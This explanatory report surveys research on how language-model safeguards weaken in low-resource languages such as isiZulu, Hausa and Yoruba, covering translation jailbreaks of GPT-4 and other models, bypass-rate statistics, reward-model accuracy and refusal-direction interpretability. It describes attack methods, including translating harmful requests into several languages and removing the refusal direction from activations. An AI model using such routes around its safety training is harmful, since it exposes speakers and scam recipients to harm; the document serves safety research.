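# How AI safeguards and AI-enabled scams compare across languages

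## Languages, safeguards and three ways people can be harmed

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The companies that make them train the models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud, weapons or self-harm, and put further safeguards around them. They do most of this safety work in English and a few other widely used languages. The models can write in many more languages, some fluently and some badly, and people who speak those languages use the same chatbots and get scam messages too.

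### What makes a language low-resource

Researchers call a language low-resource when little digital text exists in it for a model to learn from. Many measure this by the language's share of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. This archive supplies much of the text for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns language from raw text. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, count a language as high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource if it is between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it is below 0.1%.

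*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) uses the same 0.1% cut-off and gives the shares of four African languages in the archive: 0.0095% each for Afrikaans and Kiswahili (Swahili), 0.0011% for isiZulu (about one page in 90,000) and 0.0007% for isiXhosa. English makes up 43.8% of the archive, according to *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024).

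The number of people who speak a language is a separate measure. Stats SA, South Africa's national statistics office, recorded 14.6 million people in its 2022 census who mostly spoke isiZulu at home, 9.8 million who mostly spoke isiXhosa and 6.4 million who mostly spoke Afrikaans. The United Nations says Kiswahili has over 200 million speakers. The contrast is clear in two small European languages for which Kanepajs and colleagues list both figures.

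| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Speakers | Whom the speaker figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 0.4487% | 5.5 million | Native speakers in the EU |
| Estonian | 0.1285% | 0.98 million | Native speakers in the EU |
| Afrikaans | 0.0095% | 6.4 million | Main home language, South Africa |
| Kiswahili | 0.0095% | Over 200 million | All speakers |
| isiZulu | 0.0011% | 14.6 million | Main home language, South Africa |
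| isiXhosa | 0.0007% | 9.8 million | Main home language, South Africa |

The archive holds roughly 1,700 times as much text per speaker in Estonian as in isiZulu. The figure is imprecise because the two papers drew on the archive at different dates and the census leaves out isiZulu speakers abroad, but correcting for both would not close the gap. Afrikaans, which is also spoken in South Africa, has less than half as many home speakers there as isiZulu but nearly nine times as much text in the archive.

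Part of the explanation is whether schools, governments and publishers use a language. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) used groupings from *Ethnologue*, a catalogue of the world's languages, based on size and institutional support. It found 46% of large languages with institutional support in Common Crawl, against 3% of large languages that communities keep alive without it. Official status doesn't guarantee that a language is well represented, though. isiZulu has official status, and so does Hindi, the third most spoken language in the world, which was missing from the top 20 non-English languages when *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) sorted Common Crawl pages by language.

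Resource labels vary between papers, even though the percentages make them look precise. Deng and colleagues class Bengali, which has 285 million native speakers, as low-resource, while Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, use a broader measure of available data and put it in the middle group. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, treat Swahili as mid-resource because more curated datasets are available for it than for Hausa, though they acknowledge that its share of Common Crawl would make it low-resource. Two papers that report a rate for "low-resource languages" may therefore be averaging over quite different sets of languages, so comparing results for a named language is safer. The estimate that 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages, which Kanepajs and colleagues repeat, also depends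 on the definition. It comes from work that sorts languages by labelled and unlabelled data, and a strict Common Crawl cut-off would cover a different population.

### From the request to the recipient

Up to four kinds of protection can come between a harmful request and a person who gets hurt.

Safety training is the safeguard inside the model. After pre-training, the developer trains the model further so that it declines harmful requests and behaves acceptably. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge sample answers and the developer trains a second model to imitate their judgements. The developer then adjusts the main model until its answers score well with the second. Before release, testers try to get past the safeguards so that the company can fix the weak spots, which is called red-teaming. A refusal is a response in which the model declines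 to do what a request asks, and a jailbreak is any way of getting round a refusal. Researchers usually measure failure by the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully, which many papers call the attack success rate. A model can also err by turning down a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal.

A guardrail classifier is a separate model that reads the user's prompt, the chatbot's answer or both, and labels them safe or unsafe so that the service can block what the classifier flags. Meta's Llama Guard is widely used. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) also describes classifiers for particular regions, including SEALGuard for Southeast Asian languages and LionGuard 2 for Singapore. A classifier's recall is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false positive rate is the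 share of harmless items it flags by mistake. Both measures are needed to judge a classifier, because one that flags every message in isiZulu has perfect recall in that language but also flags every harmless message.

With account monitoring, the company looks beyond individual conversations for signs that a customer is running a scam or a propaganda campaign, and can close the account. Some of those signs, such as an odd payment method or thousands of near-identical requests, look the same in any language, so this layer may depend less on language than the others do. But it exists only where a company runs the model as a service. People who download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, can run it on their own computers without an account or a classifier.

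The last automatic protection is the recipient filter, the spam, phishing or scam detector run by an email provider, phone network or messaging app. The company that runs it is usually not the one that built the language model, so the filter can analyse only the message and not the request that produced it. It can catch scams written by either a model or a person. If it misses one, protection depends on the reader's own judgement.

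Different organisations build these layers from different data. A weak layer in a given language is therefore poor evidence about the next one.

### The bypass case, the target case and the user case

In the bypass case, someone anywhere in the world uses another language to get harmful help that the model would refuse in English. Suppose a man in Manchester who speaks only English asks a chatbot to help him forge invoices, and it refuses. He then uses an online translator to send the request in isiZulu, gets a usable answer, and cheats firms in Manchester with the forged invoices.

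In the target case, people receive AI-written scams or propaganda in a language they speak. For example, a retired teacher near Durban might get a text message in good isiZulu about a pension payment that she must confirm by Friday. The senders live abroad and speak no isiZulu, so they used a model to write it.

In the user case, speakers of a language use a chatbot themselves and get weaker protection. A mother in Mombasa asks, in Kiswahili, whether she can treat her child's fever with a product from the market. The chatbot suggests a dose, though in English it would have warned her against the product. This example is invented, like the other two, but Lemofouet and colleagues cite a similar real case from work by Inuwa-Dutse, in which a model answering in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe for people.

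The earliest research already described two of the cases. Deng and colleagues distinguish an "unintentional" scenario, in which non-English speakers get past the safety training without meaning to, from an "intentional" one, in which an attacker does it on purpose. Yong, Menghini and Bach separate speakers who get limited protection from outsiders who use a translation tool. Neither distinction covers the retired teacher, who never uses the chatbot.

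People often confuse the three kinds of harm and use evidence about one as evidence about another. In a 2023 experiment, Yong, Menghini and Bach got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of a set of harmful requests by translating them into low-resource languages. They translated GPT-4's answers back into English before judging them. That is the right procedure for the man in Manchester, who wants the content, does not care how the isiZulu reads, and may not harm anyone who speaks it. The procedure doesn't show whether the isiZulu would have fooled anyone in Durban, since translation can smooth over clumsy phrasing that a native speaker would notice.

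The target case doesn't need a jailbreak either. A request for a polite reminder about a pension payment looks harmless in every language, because the fraud lies in who sends the message and why. A better filter on the teacher's phone might therefore protect her much more than better refusals in isiZulu. To assess her risk, researchers have to measure how well models write the language, what the filters catch and what readers believe, because a harmful-response rate covers none of these.

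A subtler problem with the user case is that Deng and colleagues tested translated prompts, not questions that users had asked. They took 315 harmful English prompts, most of them from an existing red-teaming collection, had native speakers translate them into nine languages, and counted unsafe answers. From the results they infer that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to come across harmful content unintentionally. But the experiment shows only how a model responds once somebody has asked such a question. The inference holds only if these speakers ask such questions about as often as others do, and if the translated prompts resemble what they would ask. Some surely do, such as the paper's example of a question about hiding self-harm. But the mother's question about a market product might have no equivalent in a collection originally written in English.

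Even the meaning of a score depends on the case. Marx and Dunaiski sort answers into safe, harmful, and a third group for answers that are nonsense or miss the point. A nonsense answer to an attacker means the attack failed, but the chatbot has also failed if it gives nonsense to a person who needs help or refuses them unnecessarily.

The cases share causes, and one fix can sometimes help with more than one of them. A model that reliably detects dangerous requests in isiZulu guards against the man in Manchester and also protects isiZulu speakers who ask for something that would hurt them. But the interests can also conflict. A company worried only about outsiders could shut off isiZulu altogether, which would close that route but leave 14.6 million people without the chatbot in their home language. Kanepajs and colleagues knew of no documented case of a developer cutting off a language entirely,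 but they note milder measures with a similar drawback, such as instructing a model to "think in English", which may make it safer but less useful for questions tied to a particular language.

### The language gap in safety research

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) give the fullest count of how much of this research deals with languages other than English, in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*. They searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly body for language technology, for papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, and found nearly 300. They checked these by hand, dropped the 28% that were not about language-model safety, and sorted the rest into three groups: English only, one other language, or multilingual, meaning two or more languages. Where a paper did not name its language, they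 looked up the datasets it used. On repeated samples, pairs of annotators agreed well, with average scores between 0.80 and 0.96 depending on the question.

| Year | English only | All other papers | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

The gap between the two columns grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. Yong, Ermis and colleagues describe it as significant and growing, which is true in absolute numbers. But the English-only share in the last column, calculated from their counts, was no higher in 2024 than in 2020, though the early years have so few papers that a single one changes the percentage considerably. Safety research as a whole seems to have grown rapidly while staying about three-quarters English-only.

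The table overstates how much research covers any one small language, because its "all other" column includes every paper that covers English plus at least one other language. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, alongside some thirty other languages. Onuoha and colleagues warn that datasets can have the same problem, since one advertised as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples may contain, for one low-resource language, only a few hundred machine-translated prompts checked by one person. Half of the English papers never name the language studied.

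The survey also found that, of 24 leading models with a published system report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming. Some developers may do this work without reporting it, so the true number could be higher. All these counts end around 2024, and the field has changed since. A 2026 review of safety work on low-resource languages by Lemofouet and colleagues found 50 relevant studies, and nearly all the training methods it describes date from 2025 or 2026. It also found that African languages still had fewer safety benchmarks than those of other multilingual regions.

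Publication counts are only indirect evidence of how models behave. A developer could protect isiZulu speakers well without publishing a paper about it, and safety training in English might carry over to isiZulu on its own. But a model can learn a language in pre-training without anyone planning for it, while someone has to decide to build and test each layer of protection in that language, and find the data to do it. Do models become able to write harmful text in a language before their safeguards work in it?

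## Why safety training weakens in some languages

Models can often write in a language before their safeguards work in it. The usual explanation is that safety training covers much less than pre-training. Pre-training uses so much text that a model can learn some isiZulu, for example, even though the language makes up a tiny share of it. Safety training uses far fewer examples, most of them in English. Researchers call this mismatched generalization, meaning that the model's skills carry over to inputs that its safety training hardly covered. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues on why safety training fails.

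On this account, a model is riskiest in languages it knows moderately well. If it knows a language too poorly, it struggles to follow any request, harmful or harmless.

### More harmful answers and more irrelevant ones

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in *The Language Barrier*. They machine-translated a set of harmful English requests into nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages and sent them to GPT-4. They then translated the answers back into English and had GPT-4 classify each one as harmful, a refusal, or irrelevant, meaning that it was nonsense or missed the point.

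In the high-resource languages, at least 98% of the answers were on topic, and at most 2% of those were harmful. In the low-resource languages, only 65% to 82% were on topic, and between 25% (Halh Mongolian) and 38% (Igbo) of those were harmful. The paper's summary puts the low-resource harmful rate at 35%, and Lucas and colleagues repeat that figure, but the nine rates in the paper average 30%.

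These rates leave out irrelevant answers, so they overstate how often an attacker gets something usable. In Kamba, a Kenyan language, 28% of the on-topic answers were harmful, but more than a third of all answers were irrelevant, so only about 18% of requests got a harmful answer.

A model can seem safe in a language because it writes that language poorly. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, found an extreme case in which a model without safety tuning scored well on refusals because it couldn't write fluent Hausa. *AfriGuard* (2026) warns similarly about refusal rates across African languages. A developer who improves a model's Hausa could therefore raise its harmful-response rate without changing its safety training.

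### Repeating the training in several languages

If the only problem were a lack of safety examples in these languages, adding some should fix it. Shen and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They translated an English safety dataset so that the training data covered five high-resource and five low-resource languages evenly. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good sample answers, then reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also tested Meta's chat version of the model.

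| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |

Before safety training, the model was almost equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages. Training created the gap because it helped the high-resource languages more, even with equal amounts of data. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language didn't help either group.

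Shen and colleagues suspect that pre-training is the cause, because a model that has seen little Hausa can't learn much from safety examples in Hausa. That is plausible, but their direct test gives it only weak support. When they repeated the fine-tuning on a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pre-training, the harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both groups, so the gap didn't change. Bad translation could also explain some of the result, since the Hausa and Kamba training examples came from a translation program. If many of them were garbled, even a model that knew the languages well would have learned little from them.

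### Do reward models guess at random?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a reward model to score answers. Researchers test a reward model by giving it pairs of answers and counting how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

In Shen and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2, a multilingual reward model scored 63.3% in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones. An extra training technique raised these scores to 65.9% and 49.9%. Lucas and colleagues use the low-resource scores to argue that safety training after pre-training can't do much in those languages, writing that reward models reach only 49–50% there "regardless of model scale". But Shen and colleagues didn't compare reward models of different sizes, so their result can't support the claim about scale. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge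 that the figure rests mainly on this one paper and needs independent replication.

If the figure holds, the main model learns nothing useful about harm from its Hausa examples, because a reward model that can't tell safe answers from harmful ones in Hausa will reward both about equally often.

The reward model's poor accuracy in low-resource languages can't fully explain why the training failed. When Shen and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned model, the harmful rate rose by 7.4 points in low-resource languages, but it also rose by 8.6 points in high-resource ones, where the reward model did better than chance. Safety training can probably carry over from one language to another. In low-resource languages, the harmful rate of Meta's chat version was 23 points lower than that of the model without safety training. Meta hasn't disclosed which languages it used, but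 Kamba, one of the low-resource languages, is unlikely to have been prominent among them.

Newer reward models do much better in some languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested reward models and other automatic evaluators in 23 languages and found that they often ranked more than 90% of pairs correctly. *mR3* (2025) reports an average of 85% for its best multilingual reward model. But the lower-resource languages Zhou and colleagues tested include Hindi and Hebrew, which have a medium share of Common Crawl.

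Results for a truly low-resource language look more like the 2024 ones. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The model's scores clearly separated safe from unsafe answers in English and Hindi, but overlapped heavily in Bodo, a language of north-east India. For one harmful question, the unsafe Bodo answer scored higher than the safe one. Near-random accuracy is therefore believable for languages such as Bodo and Kamba, but there is too little evidence to assume it for low-resource languages in general.

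A reward model can also rank answers well and still score answers in some languages too high. Zhou and colleagues found that evaluators tended to give the same answers higher scores in lower-resource languages. One reward model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly, but with the same cut-off for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A constant bonus for Ukrainian would cancel out if training only compared Ukrainian answers with each other, but it would matter if a developer filtered answers with one cut-off for all languages, or if the main model could earn a higher score by switching language.

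### How a refusal arises inside a model

These experiments compare a model's inputs with its outputs. If two models answer a harmful request in Yoruba, one may have failed to detect that the request was harmful, while the other detected it and answered anyway. Their answers would look the same, so researchers have to examine the models' internal activity to tell the two failures apart.

A model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers called an activation. A series of layers then updates each activation based on the surrounding text. In the middle layers of a safety-trained model, the activation at the end of a harmful request usually differs in a consistent way from the activation at the end of a harmless one. Researchers describe this difference by saying that the model recognises harm.

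The later layers turn the activation into probabilities for the first word of the answer. If the pattern for harm is strong enough, openings such as "Sorry" become likely, and the model goes on to refuse. Recognizing harm and refusing are therefore separate steps, and either can fail.

To measure the pattern, researchers average the activations for many harmful prompts, do the same for many harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result works like an arrow pointing from harmless to harmful. Scaled to a length of 1, it is the refusal direction, *v*. Some papers call it the harmfulness direction. Projecting a prompt's activation *h* onto it gives a single score:

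s = h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If *h* is (3, 1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), then the score *s* is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. A higher score means the prompt is further towards the harmful side. In a simplified picture, the model refuses once the score passes a threshold.

Researchers can also change the activation while the model is running. Adding some of *v* (steering) should increase refusals, and removing the part of *h* that lies along *v* should reduce them. If refusals change this way, the direction helps cause them and doesn't just accompany them.

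*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) ran the removal test in 14 languages. Removing a direction computed from English prompts made models comply with many more harmful requests in the other languages too. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had much the same effect. Languages therefore seem to share a refusal mechanism, at least in part.

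Wang and colleagues found that activations for harmful and harmless requests formed less distinct clusters in other languages than in English, and they attributed the refusals that still fail in those languages to this weaker recognition of harm. Their figures fit this explanation poorly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the clusters were more distinct in Yoruba than in German, with scores of 0.32 and 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. Yet the model complied with 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. The open model Qwen2.5 7B showed the same mismatch.

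### Evidence that the action step fails

Aziz, Hanif and Koto tested the recognition explanation directly in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (June 2026). They extended the prompts used by Wang and colleagues to 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each, and ran them on three open models. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each model refused.

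| Model | 10 high-resource languages | 7 medium-resource languages | 6 low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

The models refused only about 10% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, so most of their refusals there were still related to harm. Qwen2.5 was an exception in Yoruba, where it refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones.

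Aziz and colleagues then computed a single direction from all ten high-resource languages and projected the low-resource prompts onto it to score them. They measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts using AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance, including some where the model rarely refused. Harmful prompts still tended to score higher than harmless ones, but their scores had shifted downwards, so fewer reached the range in which the model refuses.

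The steering test supports this. Removing the direction cut refusals in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen2.5 and below 15% in the other two models. In Qwen2.5, adding the direction restored refusals in low-resource languages, though it had to be added more strongly than in high-resource languages.

Steering a model towards refusal on every prompt would make it refuse harmless requests too. So Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's activations and steered only when it flagged a prompt as harmful. They adjusted the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%.

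The models still answered about a third of the harmful prompts, for different reasons. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the answered prompts. In Qwen2.5, it had flagged 68% of them, but the model answered even after steering. The worst case was Amharic, where Qwen2.5 answered 52% of all harmful prompts despite a correct flag and steering. The paper's title therefore simplifies its results. Its more careful conclusion is only that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures.

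The evidence has other limitations. The prompts were machine translations. The automatic judge counted some answers as refusals that human checkers did not, so the true refusal rates may be lower. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections, so the direction may partly reflect differences in topic or phrasing. A researcher may be able to detect from an activation that a prompt is harmful even if the model makes little use of that information.

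### Two studies that found a weaker signal

Two other 2026 studies looked inside models of similar size and found less carry-over from English. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) built LoDNA, a dataset in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They machine-translated prompts from an English safety test, and native speakers corrected the translations, then rewrote them to fit local usage.

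For each language, they computed the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activation, *r*, and asked how much of the English difference it reproduced:

retained share = (r(English) · r(language)) ÷ (r(English) · r(English)) × 100%

A full match would give 100%. A negative result means that harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones, on average, along the English direction. Of the 12 model-language pairs in the main results, 11 retained less than 10%, and 6 were negative for the literal translations. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. The rewritten prompts gave similar results, so local phrasing wasn't the main problem.

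Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely the models were to begin a response with a standard refusal phrase. The average was about 1%. These estimates don't match the activation results well. Hausa had the weakest link to the English direction but the highest refusal probability, at nearly 4%. They treat the estimates as supplementary, partly because a model that writes the language badly may fail to produce the expected phrase for that reason alone.

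In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B in 18 languages across four resource tiers. They paired each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless version that replaced only the harmful phrase and kept the sentence structure and length. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use a model's activations to distinguish the two versions. Because the versions are so closely matched, the probe is less likely to mistake a difference in topic or style for harm.

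In the third tier (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), the probes still did well, with AUC scores of at least 0.85, but the signal often fell short of the refusal threshold. In the lowest tier (Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese), recognition also weakened. The probes for Yoruba and Zulu performed close to chance in the later layers.

Ifebi and colleagues also measured the angle between the patterns for harm in English and in other languages. An angle of 0 degrees means the patterns line up completely, and 90 degrees means they have nothing in common. The angle was 40 to 65 degrees for the top tier of languages and about 85 to 90 degrees for the lowest.

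### Where the three studies agree and conflict

All three studies found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages activate the refusal direction too weakly. Aziz et al. and Ifebi et al. also agree that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In an example from Oppong et al., the open model Mistral answered a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it had evidently understood the request.

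The findings seem to conflict partly because they use different measures. The retained share measures the size of the signal, while AUC measures only how often harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. Suppose harmful prompts score 10 points above harmless ones on average in English but only 1 point above them in Hausa. The retained share is then 10%. But if scores within each group of Hausa prompts vary by only a few tenths of a point, nearly every harmful prompt still outscores nearly every harmless one, and the AUC is close to 1. The surviving signal can therefore be small, as Oppong and colleagues report, and still be usable, as Aziz and colleagues report.

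This doesn't explain the negative results. Oppong and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored below harmless ones on average for Amharic in Llama and for Swahili in Qwen2.5. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored higher, as usual, for both languages in both model families. They used different prompts and layers, and they drew their direction from ten languages instead of English alone. Models also break Amharic words into many small tokens, which Oppong and colleagues warn may distort the measurements. Nobody seems to have run both measures on the same prompts, which would be the obvious way to resolve the disagreement.

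The studies also disagree about Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues could detect harmful Yoruba prompts from the models' activations well above chance, while the probes that Ifebi and colleagues trained did little better than guessing in late layers. This may be because Ifebi and colleagues used matched prompts, and a difference of one phrase is harder to detect than a difference between two collections of prompts. If so, the result from Aziz and colleagues may overstate how well these models recognise harm in Yoruba.

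The studies also disagree about whether a model can fail to refuse after a strong signal. Ifebi and colleagues never observed this, but Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 still answered many Amharic requests after they added the direction. They may have added too little of it, or the model may need more than this one direction to refuse in Amharic.

The steering results deserve the most weight because they come from changing the signal, while Oppong and colleagues describe their own evidence as correlational. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) also reports restoring refusals in Yoruba by strengthening the English direction. A weak link between recognition and refusal is therefore the better-supported explanation for languages that a model handles fairly well. Recognition probably fails too in the lowest-resource languages, but which languages belong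 in that group depends on the model. In Swahili, for example, Gemma 2 refused 86% of harmful requests, while Qwen2.5 refused 23%.

### Whether the findings apply to larger models

Researchers need access to a model's activations for this work, so all three studies used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues used a 2023 model of the same size for their training experiments. The results may not hold for frontier models, the most capable ones, which are much larger. Those models may have learned more of each language, and their developers may have given them more safety training outside English.

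Commercial models can show the same gap in behaviour. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but 35% to 55% in West African languages, though the test had only 14 prompts. Outside researchers can see the model's answers but not its activations, so they can't check whether it failed to recognise the requests as harmful or recognised them but failed to refuse.

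## How often models comply with harmful requests in low-resource languages

Researchers have reported harmful-response rates in low-resource languages ranging from a few percent to 79%. Models have improved since the highest figures appeared in 2023, but much of the spread comes from how each study counted. Translating a harmful request, without any other trick, now usually fails against the commercial models researchers have tested. It still works often enough to matter in some languages, and some models are less safe in English.

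### What the 79% figure counts

Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, an English test collection, into twelve languages. They sorted GPT-4's answers by hand according to whether it engaged with the request, rejected it or gave an unclear answer. The table shows the results for English and the four low-resource languages.

| Language | Engaged | Rejected | Unclear |
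|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| isiZulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guaraní | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The 79% figure counts a request as successful if GPT-4 engaged with it in at least one of the four languages, and no single language reached that rate. This is a sensible measure for an attacker, who can try all four for a few cents. Someone who picked one of the four at random would have succeeded only 35% of the time. When success in at least one of four languages is counted, the rate was 22% for medium-resource languages and 11% for high-resource ones.

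Trying several languages helped so much because a request that failed in one often succeeded in another. If success in each language had been independent of the others, trying all four would have worked 84% of the time, close to the actual result.

GPT-4 rejected fewer than one in twenty harmful requests in Hmong, so its safety training gave Hmong speakers almost no protection. GPT-4's poor Hmong kept the rate of harmful answers down. Many of the unclear answers in low-resource languages just identified the language or translated the request into English. In others, GPT-4 misread a word, for example taking the "script" in a request for a hacking script to mean a play.

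Using MultiJail, their own collection of 315 prompts, Deng and colleagues got almost the same headline figure for GPT-4 by coincidence. A deliberate attacker who could also switch between languages got unsafe answers from GPT-4 79.05% of the time and from ChatGPT nearly 100% of the time.

MultiJail has since become a common test, so its flaws affect later results too. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to rate its Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations, who rated 40 of 945 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. A prompt about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up. Some of the English originals are also odd choices for a test of harmful requests. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using your credit card online, and a model that refused to answer it would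 be scored as safe.

### Whether translation alone still works

Marx and Dunaiski, of Stellenbosch University in South Africa, sent MultiJail prompts to seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa. They machine-translated each prompt, then translated it back and compared the result with the original on three automatic measures to screen out garbled translations. They kept only the 47 prompts that scored more than one standard deviation above the average for their language on all three measures.

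Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of these prompts in any language. Its rate was 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. In 2023, GPT-4 had engaged with 53% of a different set of isiZulu requests. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation alone is no longer an effective attack.

Every model gave harmful answers least often in English, but the link with language was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). A test with 47 prompts can easily miss a gap of a few percentage points, so this result is weak evidence that language makes no difference.

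*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar level for Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered none of 75 English prompts unsafely, but it did so for 35 of 375 prompts (9.3%) in five other languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. The paper contrasts this with the 79% from 2023 and suggests that two more years of multilingual safety training may explain the difference. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the 9.3% is an average across languages, and the corresponding 2023 average for low-resource languages was 35%, measured with a different model and different prompts.

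*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026), the study with the most languages, found higher rates. It tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Depending on the model, between 21.9% and 44.4% of the requests handled safely in English got an unsafe answer after translation.

This measure is the conditional bypass rate. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in English, handles 80 safely and gives unsafe answers to 20. The researcher then sends the same 100 requests in isiZulu. Of the 80 that were safe in English, 20 now get unsafe answers. Of the 20 that were unsafe in English, 16 are unsafe again and 4 get refusals. The harmful-response rate has risen from 20% to 36%, and the conditional bypass rate is:

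bypass rate = (safe in English but unsafe in isiZulu) ÷ (safe in English) = 20 ÷ 80 = 25%

The measure excludes the 20 requests that were answered in English, because nobody needs a translator to get those answers. It therefore suits the bypass case, but it is a poor guide to how safe a model is for isiZulu speakers, for whom the 36% figure is the relevant one. It also ignores the 4 requests that were refused only in isiZulu, so it can't show that a model is safer in isiZulu than in English.

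Chance can also inflate the rate. If a model gave an unsafe answer one time in five, at random, in every language, its conditional bypass rate would be 20% even though translation made no difference. Sending the English requests a second time would show how much of a bypass rate is due to chance.

Rankings based on this measure can depend on how it is calculated. Migone calculated the rates from the same answers in three ways that should all estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank. In an invented example, model A handles 95 of 100 English requests safely and fails on 30 of those 95 in isiZulu, while model B handles 60 safely and fails on 18 of those. Model A looks slightly worse, at 32% against 30%. But B's rate excludes many difficult requests because B had already answered them unsafely in English. If the researcher counts only the 55 requests that both models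 handled safely in English, and A fails on 11 of them and B on 15, then B looks worse, at 27% against 20%.

Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. Commercial translation systems produced the prompts, people checked samples, and an automated grader judged more than 210,000 answers, about 270 per model in each language. Some of the prompts were harmless. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60–90% higher in the Niger-Congo family, which includes isiZulu and Yoruba, and in the Nilo-Saharan family than in low-resource Indo-European languages. For example, if the unsafe rate in the Indo-European languages were 30%, the rate in the other two families would be about 41–45%.

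Machine translation may also be worse in those families, and Migone acknowledges that garbled translations could help explain why some families look riskier than others. Migone also has a commercial interest, as a vice president at the company (Welo Data, 2026), which sells multilingual testing to AI developers. The size of the study makes it valuable, but an independent team should repeat it.

### When English is the least safe language

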